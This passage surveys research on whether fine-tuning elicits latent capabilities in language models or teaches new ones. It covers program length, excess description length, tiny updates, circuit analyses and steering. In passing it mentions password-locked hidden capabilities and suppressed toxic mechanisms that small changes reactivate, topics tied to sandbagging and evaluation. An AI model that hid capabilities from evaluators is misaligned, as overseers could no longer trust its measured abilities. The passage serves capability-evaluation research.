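On GSM8K, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. In translation from English to French, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4. The models needed longer programs for IFEval, which tests whether they follow checkable instructions. Their best scores there came from programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, which is still tiny compared with the terabytes of pre-training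 data.

For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, prompts scored highest among the shortest programs, compressed data among medium-length ones, and LoRA among the longest. Earlier researchers had argued separately that adaptation is superficial because it needs only a few examples, a few changed weights or a prompt. These three approaches are all points on one curve of score against program length.

### Replies to two critics

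Raghavendra and colleagues object that accuracy keeps rising with more examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that any claim about short programs has to name a target score, because the last few points can require far more information than all the others. Olmo 3 32B reaches 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, and even their longest programs scored barely higher. Accuracy can therefore keep rising with more examples even if most of the performance takes little information to bring out.

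The reply works, but it makes the hypothesis claim less. Vergara-Browne and colleagues set no threshold for how short a program must be, or how high it must score, for adaptation to count as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one. Without such a threshold, an experiment could not refute the hypothesis outright and could only show that adaptation is more superficial for one task than for another.

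Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reply to Chen and colleagues' finding that a new output layer recovers only part of the improvement in mathematics. Training only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B produced programs that were neither short nor accurate. Their length is unsurprising because output layers are large, with 131 million numbers in that of Llama 2 7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to restrict "superficial" to knowledge that a single linear layer can read out.

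The point about the word is fair, but Chen and colleagues tested where in the network the change has to happen, whereas program length measures how many bits it takes to describe the change. A change can lie deep in the network and still be short to describe.

### Before and after the developers' fine-tuning

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models with random weights, pre-trained models, and models fully fine-tuned by their developers. With random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, the best program reached 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits long. After the developers' fine-tuning, making the program longer than 10,000 bits had little effect. In their account, pre-training makes good performance reachable, and fine-tuning greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

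The best scores also rose, which fits the account less neatly. The highest GSM8K score that any of their programs reached from the pre-trained SmolLM3 was 58.4%, even when fine-tuning all of its weights. Starting from the version that SmolLM3's developers had fine-tuned, they reached 82.8%. A tester who had taken 58.4% as the ceiling for anything built from the pre-trained model would have been wrong by 24 points. The developers had far more data and computing power, so the extra points could still come from elicitation under a larger budget, or from something new, and program length can't be used to tell which.

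Part of the change also has a simpler explanation. The developers of both models had included the training problems for GSM8K and IFEval in their fine-tuning data, so the weights already contained much of the information that a program would otherwise have to supply. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledged this and added two other tasks, translation and a test of logical inference between sentences, to separate the effects.

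### A short program can be expensive to find

All these lengths are upper bounds, and some are very loose. On GSM8K, the pre-trained SmolLM3 reached its best score only with programs of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of all its weights at 16 bits each, so the program was in effect a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. The largest training set in the study is only about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes, and a program that stored this data and repeated the fine-tuning should produce the same model. So a long program is poor evidence that fine-tuning added a lot of information.

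A short program is better evidence, but the measure counts only the finished program and not the search for it, which here involved access to whole datasets and many trial runs with different settings.

A solution can take few bits to specify and still be hard to find. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt, and each attempt depends on a numbered random seed. Storing a seed that works adds only about 30 bits to a program that runs the model, because log₂ of a billion is about 30. But finding that seed takes about a billion attempts, so with any ordinary number of samples, the solution lies outside what Li and Liu call the model's accessible support.

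A short program can also give a model a new capability. The rules of a newly invented card game fit into 545 bytes, and a model that reads them might play a game it could not have known before. This is not a serious concern for GSM8K, because 545 bytes is too little to teach English and arithmetic, but it is for a narrow skill that depends on one missing fact or trick. The GSM8K result does show that the 32-billion-weight model needed very little outside information once someone had worked out what to give it.

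### Counting the bits a model absorbs

Donoway and colleagues measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning with a quantity they call excess description length (EDL). They explain it as a message between two people. Alice has fine-tuned a model on n questions with answers. Bob has the same starting model, training recipe and questions, but not the answers. Alice could send him her trained weights, but sending the answers and letting him repeat the training takes fewer bits.

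She encodes each answer with the current model, at a cost of −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it. Both then train on that answer, so their models stay identical, and go on to the next. An answer that the model already expects costs almost nothing. The total cost is the sum of the losses on all the examples, each taken just before the model trains on it. (Vergara-Browne and colleagues' compressed-data programs use nearly the same quantity, except that they have to store the questions as well.)

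Part of that total isn't learning. Even the finished model can't predict every answer perfectly, for instance because several wordings are equally good. Its average loss on new examples shows how much uncertainty remains, so Donoway and colleagues subtract that amount once for every training example:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

Here ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on question xᵢ with answer yᵢ before training on it, and L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

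Suppose a model trains on 100 examples, and its loss falls from 2 bits per answer to 0.2. In one run, the loss stays at 2 bits for the first five examples and is 0.2 from then on:

(5 × 2 + 95 × 0.2) − 100 × 0.2 = 9 bits.

In another run, the loss falls in a straight line, so it averages 1.1 bits:

100 × 1.1 − 100 × 0.2 = 90 bits.

The two runs use the same number of examples and start and end at the same loss, so you couldn't tell them apart by testing the model before and after training. Donoway and colleagues think the first pattern suggests elicitation, because very little information was enough to improve the model, while the second suggests teaching, their word for creation.

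The EDL depends on the training recipe as well as the model. A learning rate ten times smaller usually makes the loss fall more slowly, which can raise the EDL even though the model and data are the same. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference in how efficiently recipes extract information, and advise keeping the recipe fixed in any comparison. A learning rate that is too low can therefore make fine-tuning seem to teach a new capability when it is eliciting an existing one.

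### What raises and lowers the count

Training on random labels should give an EDL of zero. With four equally likely labels, each one takes 2 bits to encode during training. The model may memorise the training set, but new random labels still take 2 bits each, so 100 examples give 200 − 200 = 0. Researchers can therefore check an EDL measurement by shuffling the labels of a real dataset. If the EDL stays high, something is wrong with the measurement.

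A single example can be worth several bits if it settles which rule applies. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely, and for a certain question seven of them give the answer "no" and one gives "yes". The model then expects "yes" with probability 1/8. If the answer turns out to be "yes", it costs 3 bits, and from then on the model knows the rule and gets every later question right. (Donoway and colleagues cap the contribution of one example at the entropy of its label, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer. That cap holds on average, but a surprising answer can exceed it.)

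The model already had all eight rules, and the example only picked one out. Donoway and colleagues use this idea to explain why elicitation can work with so little data. They illustrate it with the question "What is 2 + 2?", where "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all possible answers until an example shows which kind is wanted.

Learning a format can produce a similar pattern. If every answer has to begin with "The answer is", the model learns those words within a few examples and the loss drops steeply, even if the model still can't do the task. EDL per example may rise again later, as the model learns the task. Raghavendra and colleagues' error counts followed a similar course. To keep format learning out of the measurement, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that carry the answer, or teaching the model the format beforehand.

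Rare skills barely affect this measurement because the final loss is averaged over all the test questions. A rule that lowers the loss by 2 bits on 1% of questions lowers the average by only 0.02 bits. Someone testing for one rare and dangerous skill would have to run the whole measurement on questions about that skill.

For teaching, Donoway and colleagues analyse a task with many separate concepts, each of which the model has to see at least once. EDL per example rises at first, because covering more concepts makes more of the test predictable. It peaks at about 1.8 examples per concept, then falls as further examples repeat what the model has already learned. In the table below, the teaching column applies their formula to 100 concepts, with a loss of 2 bits per answer before the model has seen the relevant concept and 0.2 bits afterwards. The elicitation column extends the earlier run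 in which the loss dropped after five examples, so its total stays at 9 bits however many examples follow.

| Number of training examples | Elicitation: bits per example | Teaching: bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 179 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.18 |

After ten examples, the model has absorbed more information in the elicitation run than in the teaching run, so a single measurement on a small dataset would lead to the wrong conclusion. Whether the measurement rises or falls as the dataset grows is more informative.

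This pattern can fail when the missing capability consists of one simple rule. The model could learn the rule from a few examples, so EDL per example would fall from the start even though the capability was entirely absent before fine-tuning. EDL measures how much information a particular training recipe needed, which is good evidence about whether the capability was already present but not a direct measure of it.

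### Does the pattern appear in real models?

Donoway and colleagues summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a model trained on simple children's stories. EDL per token fell steadily with dataset size in the elicitation cases and rose at first in the teaching cases. It dropped to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels.

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with the usual symbols, and then measured how much information fine-tuning on the target task needed. The earlier training cut that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from teaching to elicitation. In most studies nobody knows for certain whether a capability was present before fine-tuning, but these researchers had taught the model the capability themselves, so they could check the measure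 against a known answer.

*Bits That Count* (2026) extends the same approach to reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It reports that a few bits in a single example are often enough to achieve a large part of a model's best performance, and that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable scores. The measurements also predict when LoRA will do worse than training all the weights. Donoway and colleagues report that LoRA starts to fall behind at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of absorbed information per trained parameter in elicitation, but only above about 1 bit in teaching.

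So far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning there is no fixed list of answers for Alice to send.

### How few numbers need to change?

A simpler approach, which also works for reinforcement learning, is to limit how many numbers training may change. A number stored in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information, so the size of the update puts a hard limit on how much information it can contain.

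*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) applies this limit to pre-trained models. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and its fully fine-tuned version. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As more weights are trained, the share recovered fits a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off, across tasks, model families and model sizes. At 16 bits each, 10,000 weights hold at most 20 kilobytes. A better choice of weights might need fewer, so these counts, like the program lengths, are upper bounds on the minimum.

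Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further with reinforcement learning. Ordinary LoRA can't shrink below millions of trained numbers in a large model, so they designed a version called TinyLoRA. It changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … ) Vᵀ.

U, S and V come from W and describe the few directions in which it acts most strongly. The matrices P₁, P₂ and so on are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the multipliers v₁, v₂ and so on. Every weight matrix in the network can share the same multipliers, so a single number can be enough to specify the whole update.

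Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 parameters (26 bytes), and to 95% by training 120. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT makes the model absorb everything in a demonstration, including incidental wording, because nothing in the data marks which parts matter. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is about success at the task. This would explain why a very small update is enough for reinforcement learning.

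As many as 12 of the 15 points gained on GSM8K could come from differences in prompting and answer format rather than better mathematical ability. In the paper's second set of tests, which takes its baselines from an earlier study, the same model scores 88.2% before fine-tuning. The harder tests in that set are more informative. The table shows the average over GSM8K and five harder mathematics benchmarks.

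| Starting model | Untrained | About 200 numbers trained | All weights trained | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 48.0 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |

The first two models had already been through instruction training, which had elicited much of their ability before the experiment began. The third, a mathematics model without the "Instruct" label, recovered far less from an update of the same size. It needed 392 trained numbers to recover 70% of the gain, and even with 100,000 it did not match full training. The paper's most striking results therefore come from improving already tuned models a little further, and are weaker evidence of how large an update a base model needs.

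The results may also depend on the model family. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. They theorize that the model already contained the knowledge it needed and only its style had to change, for example towards longer answers. They did not test this directly, though larger updates did tend to produce longer answers.

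Finding those 26 bytes took a lot of computation. The researchers trained on about 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of some 90,000 graded solutions, and they repeated this for seven learning rates. Like a short program, the small update shows only that the improvement can be described briefly once someone has found it.

Several other updates that people describe as tiny are much larger than this. Ward, Riechers and Shai used a LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible, on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and recovered 73–90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* puts the size of such a LoRA at 0.03% of the model's weights. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is about 10 million numbers, or 20 megabytes at 16 bits each. That is enough space to hold many large textbooks, so the size limit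 alone does little to restrict what fine-tuning could add.

The same work also tested supervised fine-tuning on 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. The 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Instruct recovered a substantial part of the reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved only slightly or got worse, which suggests that the larger model already had something the smaller ones lacked. However, the smaller models got better at predicting the text of new solutions. They would therefore score as having absorbed useful information on a loss-based measure like EDL, even though they were hardly any better at solving problems.

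## What changes inside a model when it is fine-tuned?

The number of examples, bits or trained weights measures the size of an update, but not its effect inside the network. A small update could switch on a mechanism from pre-training or build a small new one. Researchers try to tell which happened by comparing the network's internal workings before and after fine-tuning. This is difficult with large language models because nobody knows in detail how they perform most tasks, so it is hard to recognise a mechanism that was already there.

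Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by using small models and tasks of their own design. They made some of the models with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They pre-trained others in the usual way, on strings of letters from an artificial grammar, to do simple tasks such as counting occurrences of a certain letter.

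### A wrapper around an old capability

In the main experiment, the model learned in pre-training to count certain letters, mostly a's, and the researchers then fine-tuned it to count only b's. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a. A model that could count a's could therefore get every training answer right by counting the a's and adding one.

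Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. The old computation runs as before, and a small new part converts its result into the answer the model was fine-tuned to give. If fine-tuning added a wrapper here, the model should still compute the number of a's, even though it no longer gives that number as its answer.

To find the old counter, researchers pruned the fine-tuned model, searching for the neurons whose deletion would most improve its accuracy at counting a's. When the model had rarely practised counting b's in pre-training and was fine-tuned with a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and made it less accurate at counting b's. Deleting neurons can't add a counter, so the old one must have survived fine-tuning.

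They also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In most of the fine-tuned models, probes could still read the number of a's about as well as in the pre-trained model. This is weaker evidence than the pruning, because a probe is trained on the counting task and might do some of the counting itself.

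Finally, they trained the fine-tuned models to count a's again and compared them with a control model that had learned to count b's in pre-training instead. Models that had practised counting b's fairly often in pre-training recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 training steps. Models that had rarely practised it needed about 3,000, and the control needed 4,500. So recovery was sometimes very fast, but 3,000 steps against 4,500 is only a modest saving. (Greenblatt and colleagues later tried a similar kind of retraining on capabilities hidden behind a password.)

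### Where fine-tuning went deeper

The results depended on the fine-tuning learning rate and on how common the relevant task, counting b's, had been in pre-training. That task made up 0.1%, about 10%, or 30% of the counting tasks in pre-training, and the fine-tuning learning rate was a tenth or a hundredth of the average pre-training rate.

With 0.1% practice, models learned to count b's properly only when fine-tuned at the higher learning rate on strings where the shortcut sometimes failed. With more practice, they learned it even when most of the training strings allowed the shortcut. Their accuracy was low before fine-tuning, so Jain and colleagues conclude that these models acquired the ability during fine-tuning, although they could also have already had it in an unreliable form.

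Fine-tuning sometimes damaged the old counter. Probes read the number of a's less accurately when the model had rarely practised counting b's and the learning rate was higher. A Tracr model kept attending to a's unless the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut.

The paper claims that fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying capabilities. That holds for gentle fine-tuning on data that a wrapper can solve, but the experiment's data made a wrapper an easy solution. If counting the a's and adding one always gives the correct answer, the model can fit the data without learning another method. It is unclear how often real fine-tuning data allows such a simple solution. Even when an old capability survives, fine-tuning may also have created a new one, because a network can keep its counter for a's and build another for b's.

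Jain and colleagues repeated part of the work with language models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table compares one of these models with a control model whose pre-training data contained no twists. It shows the share of each model's stories that an automatic classifier judged to contain a twist.

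| Steps of training on twists | Model that had unlearned twists | Model that had never seen them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models started from the same score, and the one pre-trained on stories with twists improved much faster. A latent capability and an absent one can therefore look the same until training begins. But the control model also eventually reached 81%, so fine-tuning could add a skill that pre-training had left out, at least a narrow one in a model that could already write stories. The samples may have been very small, since nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of one sixteenth.

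### The same circuit before and after

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, did a similar comparison on a full-sized language model, Llama-7B, using a task that requires keeping track of objects. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Llama-7B got 66% of these right, while two versions fine-tuned only on arithmetic got 82%.

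To explain the gain, the researchers first looked for the circuit behind this task in Llama-7B, meaning a small part of the network that can perform the task more or less by itself. Their circuit consisted of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to a later one. They ran the model on a prompt and on a scrambled version with other boxes and objects, then copied the activations on a single connection from the scrambled run into the original run. If the probability of the right answer dropped, that connection mattered. Using this method, called path patching, they found 90 heads, then removed those that contributed almost nothing, leaving 72.

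The 72 heads work in four groups, one after another. When the question is about Box F, the first group gathers information around the earlier mention of Box F. The second finds the matching object's position in the list, and the third passes this position to the end of the prompt. The fourth looks up the object at that position and outputs its name.

To test whether these 72 heads were enough, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over many prompts, so that those other heads no longer carried information about the specific prompt. They then did the same in the fine-tuned models, keeping the same 72 heads.

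| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero, so the overlap is not due to chance. The old circuit recovers at least 88% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, the figure the paper emphasises, but most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. Arithmetic training added 16 points to each model's accuracy, and the old circuit accounts for roughly 40% of that gain (7 points in Goat-7B and 6 in FLoat-7B).

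The rest of the gain requires other heads. When Prakash and colleagues traced the circuit again in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads had the same kinds of functions as the original ones, such as finding positions and fetching objects. They therefore concluded that fine-tuning enhanced the existing mechanism. This is a fair description of the method the network uses, but fine-tuning also more than doubled the number of heads involved.

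The circuit is also "the same" only in a loose sense. The 72 heads are in the same places in the network, but their weights may have changed. The analysis includes all the feed-forward layers, which process each token's information between the attention layers, in every circuit. Anything new that developed there during training would therefore count as part of the old circuit.

In another experiment, the researchers ran Llama-7B and Goat-7B on the same prompt and replaced the outputs of certain heads in Llama-7B with those from Goat-7B. Replacing the outputs of the last group, the heads that fetch the object, was enough to raise Llama-7B to the level of Goat-7B. But those heads output the name of the object, so copying their outputs comes close to copying the answer. A more informative result is that Llama-7B also improved considerably when the researchers copied only the outputs of the heads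 that pass on the position. The base model could use better information about positions, which suggests that its mechanism for looking up objects already worked well.

### Bypassing a component without removing it

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training suppresses a behaviour. They used DPO, the preference-training method of Rafailov and colleagues, to make GPT-2 medium, a small and old language model, produce less toxic text. Toxicity is a tendency, so the experiment doesn't measure capability directly, but it shows what can happen to an existing mechanism.

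Each feed-forward layer in GPT-2 medium has 4,096 units. A unit becomes active when the current activations match its trigger, and makes certain words more likely. Researchers found units that promote insults and obscenities. They confirmed the units' role by subtracting their contribution, which made the output less toxic.

On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic units barely changed, nor did any other part of the network, but the toxic units became active less often. Tiny changes in many earlier units together shifted the activations away from the region where the toxic units respond. When Lee and colleagues made a handful of the toxic units easier to trigger, the toxicity score rose to 0.458 without further training.

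The old mechanism survived here, as it did in the counting experiments, but it was masked differently. Jain and colleagues found wrappers of a few neurons, whereas Lee and colleagues found an adjustment spread across many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in DPO may explain the difference, because it discourages large changes, but they did not test this. A search for a few decisive neurons could miss a change that is spread out, so finding no wrapper is poor evidence that fine-tuning has rebuilt the mechanism.

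### Existing signals with new uses

Suppressing swear words is a much simpler change than learning to solve hard mathematics problems. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long solutions before answering. They backtrack far more than base models do, giving up one line of thought and trying another, often after the word "Wait".

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, investigated where backtracking comes from in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the answers of its reasoning model R1. They ran the base model and the fine-tuned model over the same solutions and recorded the activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted the average activations from these to get a steering vector, a direction that can be added to a model's activations while it generates text.

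The vector from the base model made the fine-tuned model backtrack about as reliably as the fine-tuned model's own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The base model's vector also did more than make the word "wait" more likely. So the base model already represented the kind of situation in which a reasoning model would backtrack.

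But neither vector made the base model itself backtrack. The base model already had the signal, and fine-tuning apparently connected it to the behaviour. Ward and colleagues stress the reuse, writing that reasoning models repurpose old representations "rather than learn new capabilities from scratch". One could equally stress that the connection is new, since the model does not backtrack without it. The measure was also narrow. It counted only the words "wait" and "hmm", so a base model that revised its work in other words would have scored zero.

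They examined only one reasoning model, and the signal was often present when the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent when it did. They therefore present the result as an existence proof and say that most of the mechanism is still unknown.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) makes a similar case about a different ability, judging how likely one's own answer is to be right. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B stated its confidence in an answer, and the researchers compared this with its uncertainty between the answer options when it answered directly. In another, it chose whether to answer a question or delegate it.

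The pre-trained model's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty better than chance, and instruction tuning and LoRA fine-tuning improved the match. Training only on the choice between answering and handing over also improved the stated confidence, although the training labels contained no confidence levels. This transfer is the study's best evidence for elicitation, because the improvement must have come through something the two tasks share, and the pre-trained model already showed a weak form of it. Interventions on the relevant directions in the activations changed the stated confidence but mostly preserved the accuracy of the answers.

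Even so, fine-tuning did more than connect an existing signal to the output. It also made information about the model's uncertainty easier to read from its activations where the model had to use it. The paper claims only "a limited form of latent metacognition".

### Steering a base model into reasoning

If the mechanisms of reasoning are already in the base model, it should be possible to trigger them without changing its weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They grouped about 430,000 sentences from reasoning models' solutions by their activations, which gave categories of reasoning step such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For most models, 10 to 20 categories covered the sentences reasonably well. For each category, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write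 that kind of sentence.

The base model then solved problems, generating every token itself, while a reasoning model processed the same text. Whenever the reasoning model's activations indicated that a certain kind of step should come next, the program added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

In the paper's first version, steering recovered up to 91% of the gap between base and reasoning models while affecting only 12% of tokens. In a 2026 revision, steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, with vectors added at about 5–12% of tokens. Their developers had trained these models by reinforcement learning directly from base models. For four models distilled from DeepSeek R1, steering recovered an average of only about 8%.

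The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows their results on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

| Training of the reasoning model | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Share of gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| Distillation from R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
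| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

The three reasoning models are about equally good, but steering reproduces far more of the performance of the one trained by reinforcement learning alone. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation also changes the mechanisms. This makes sense, because a distilled model imitates a stronger model that may reason in ways the base model can't. They acknowledge that the difference could also arise because their method of finding vectors works less well for distilled models.

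The conclusion is weaker for larger models, which the 76% average obscures. On the two sets of competition problems, steering recovered 83–107% of the gap for the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, but only 49–60% for those with 7 and 32 billion. The larger models had gained more from reinforcement learning in absolute terms, so steering recovered a smaller share of the larger gains.

The figures also changed a lot between the two versions. On GSM8K, the share recovered for Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version fell from 56% to slightly below zero. The score of Qwen2.5-32B without steering fell from 92.6% to about 69.5%, although the base model and benchmark were the same. A drop of that size could come from a different prompt, a limit on answer length or stricter grading, none of which has anything to do with reasoning. The share that steering recovers depends heavily on the base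 model's score without it.

Control experiments on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs support the claim that the vectors have specific effects. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap, compared with 20–28% with randomly chosen categories. When random directions replaced the trained vectors, the base model did worse than with no steering.

It is less clear how much the base model did by itself, because a stronger model supervised it. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens can't convey the answers, but a rough calculation shows that the steering could carry more bits than an answer contains. Each choice among 15 categories carries up to about 3.9 bits, so steering 5% of the tokens in a 600-token solution can pass on up to 117 bits, whereas a three-digit answer takes about 10. General-purpose vectors are unlikely to spell out a number, but a signal to go back and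 check, given just after a mistake, reveals that there is a mistake to find, which is information about the problem. With the 32-billion-weight model, steering at random positions still recovered 28% of the gap, so at least part of the effect doesn't depend on good timing.

The vectors were also trained on the reasoning models' text. Each vector for Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 numbers, so 15 vectors have about 23,000. The revised method adds a small network that sets the steering strength. This approach resembles fine-tuning with very few parameters.

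*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) reaches a related conclusion without looking inside the network. It compares how a small base model and a stronger reasoning model would continue the same partial answer. About 8% of the tokens account for most of the difference. They tend to come very early, when the model is choosing an approach and the base model is most uncertain about what to write next. This resembles Lin and colleagues' count of shifted tokens, but the tokens here express plans instead of polite phrases, and choosing the right plan may be most of a problem's difficulty.

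### Attention heads that become active during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) emphasize the opposite in *Thinking Sparks!*. They traced circuits for mathematics problems in base models and in models trained from them, and looked for heads that were active after training but not before, which they call emergent heads. Fine-tuning doesn't add heads to a network, so an emergent head is an existing one that has begun to play a part in the task.

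The different kinds of training left different traces:

- Distillation kept about two-thirds of the base model's active heads and all of its feed-forward layers in use, and added a substantial number of emergent heads.
- SFT on worked solutions also added many heads. About half of them appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most were still active at the end.
- Reinforcement learning with GRPO, the version of RLVR that compares each answer with its group's average, activated only a few heads at a time. Many of them dropped out again, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

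This agrees quite well with the revised results of Venhoff and colleagues, so two different methods suggest that imitating a stronger model changes more inside the network than reinforcement learning does. The pattern was less clear in the one Llama model that Park and colleagues tested, where reinforcement learning activated many more attention heads in the later stages of training and the result looked more like that of supervised fine-tuning. Park and colleagues suspect that this model started out weaker at mathematics, so training had to improve a broader set of skills.

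To find out whether the emergent heads matter, the researchers disabled 5 to 10 of them in two distilled models. They tested the models on problems from two years of the AIME mathematics competition, GPQA's science questions, and problems from the AMC, an easier mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, intact | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
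| Without emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Without heads found only in the base model's circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7 billion weights, intact | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Without emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |

The smaller model got worse on every test, though on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the drop was only one problem. The larger model improved on three of the four tests. In the smaller model, scores on two of the tests fell more when the researchers disabled heads that, according to the circuit analysis, only the base model used. Those heads evidently still contributed to the smaller model's performance, so the method doesn't cleanly separate old heads from new ones.

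The effects were larger for SFT. Disabling about ten of the heads that emerged during SFT lowered scores sharply, often to nearly zero. But in the small distilled model, disabling heads from a circuit for trivia questions also brought every score to zero. A drop like this shows that a network depends on certain heads, but not that those heads do the reasoning.

A head can also become active without any training. Park and colleagues examined Qwen3-8B, which users can switch between a thinking mode and a direct mode through the prompt. The weights are the same in both modes, yet many more heads were active in direct mode. Differences in input also weaken their comparison of models before and after training, because they traced each model's circuit on text typical of that model. The base model's text began with phrases like "To determine the molecular", and the reasoning model's with "Okay,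 so I have this problem". Some of the emergent heads may simply respond to the new style of writing.

### Can old parts make up a new capability?

The changes researchers find inside a fine-tuned model depend a good deal on what they look for. Prakash and colleagues found that the base model's circuit still worked when they tested it in Goat-7B, but they found about a hundred more heads when they traced the circuit in Goat-7B from scratch. Park and colleagues started by listing the differences between two circuits, and they found new heads. The evidence would be more convincing if a study ran both kinds of search on the same pair of models and measured how much the active heads vary between prompts without any fine-tuning.

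Even a complete account of the parts would not settle whether fine-tuning creates capabilities or reweights existing ones. In the nine-step example, the base model almost never solves the problem in one go, and fine-tuning could create that capability just by strengthening the circuit that already performs each step. The model would then have the same circuits with the same functions before and after. Conversely, training that makes a one-in-a-thousand solution reliable is elicitation, even if it involves a hundred additional attention heads.

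So circuit reuse doesn't show whether the base model could have reached a capability within a given budget. That requires sampling whole solutions from the base model, and none of these internal comparisons sampled enough to answer the question.

The choice of tasks also makes researchers more likely to find reuse. Counting letters and looking up the contents of a box are simple enough for the mechanisms to be traced. More importantly, researchers can trace a circuit in a base model only if the model can already do the task to some extent. Llama-7B answered two-thirds of the box questions correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is most likely to have created something new when the base model fails at a task completely, but then there is no base-model circuit to compare with.

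## How easily does fine-tuning recover a capability that was deliberately hidden?

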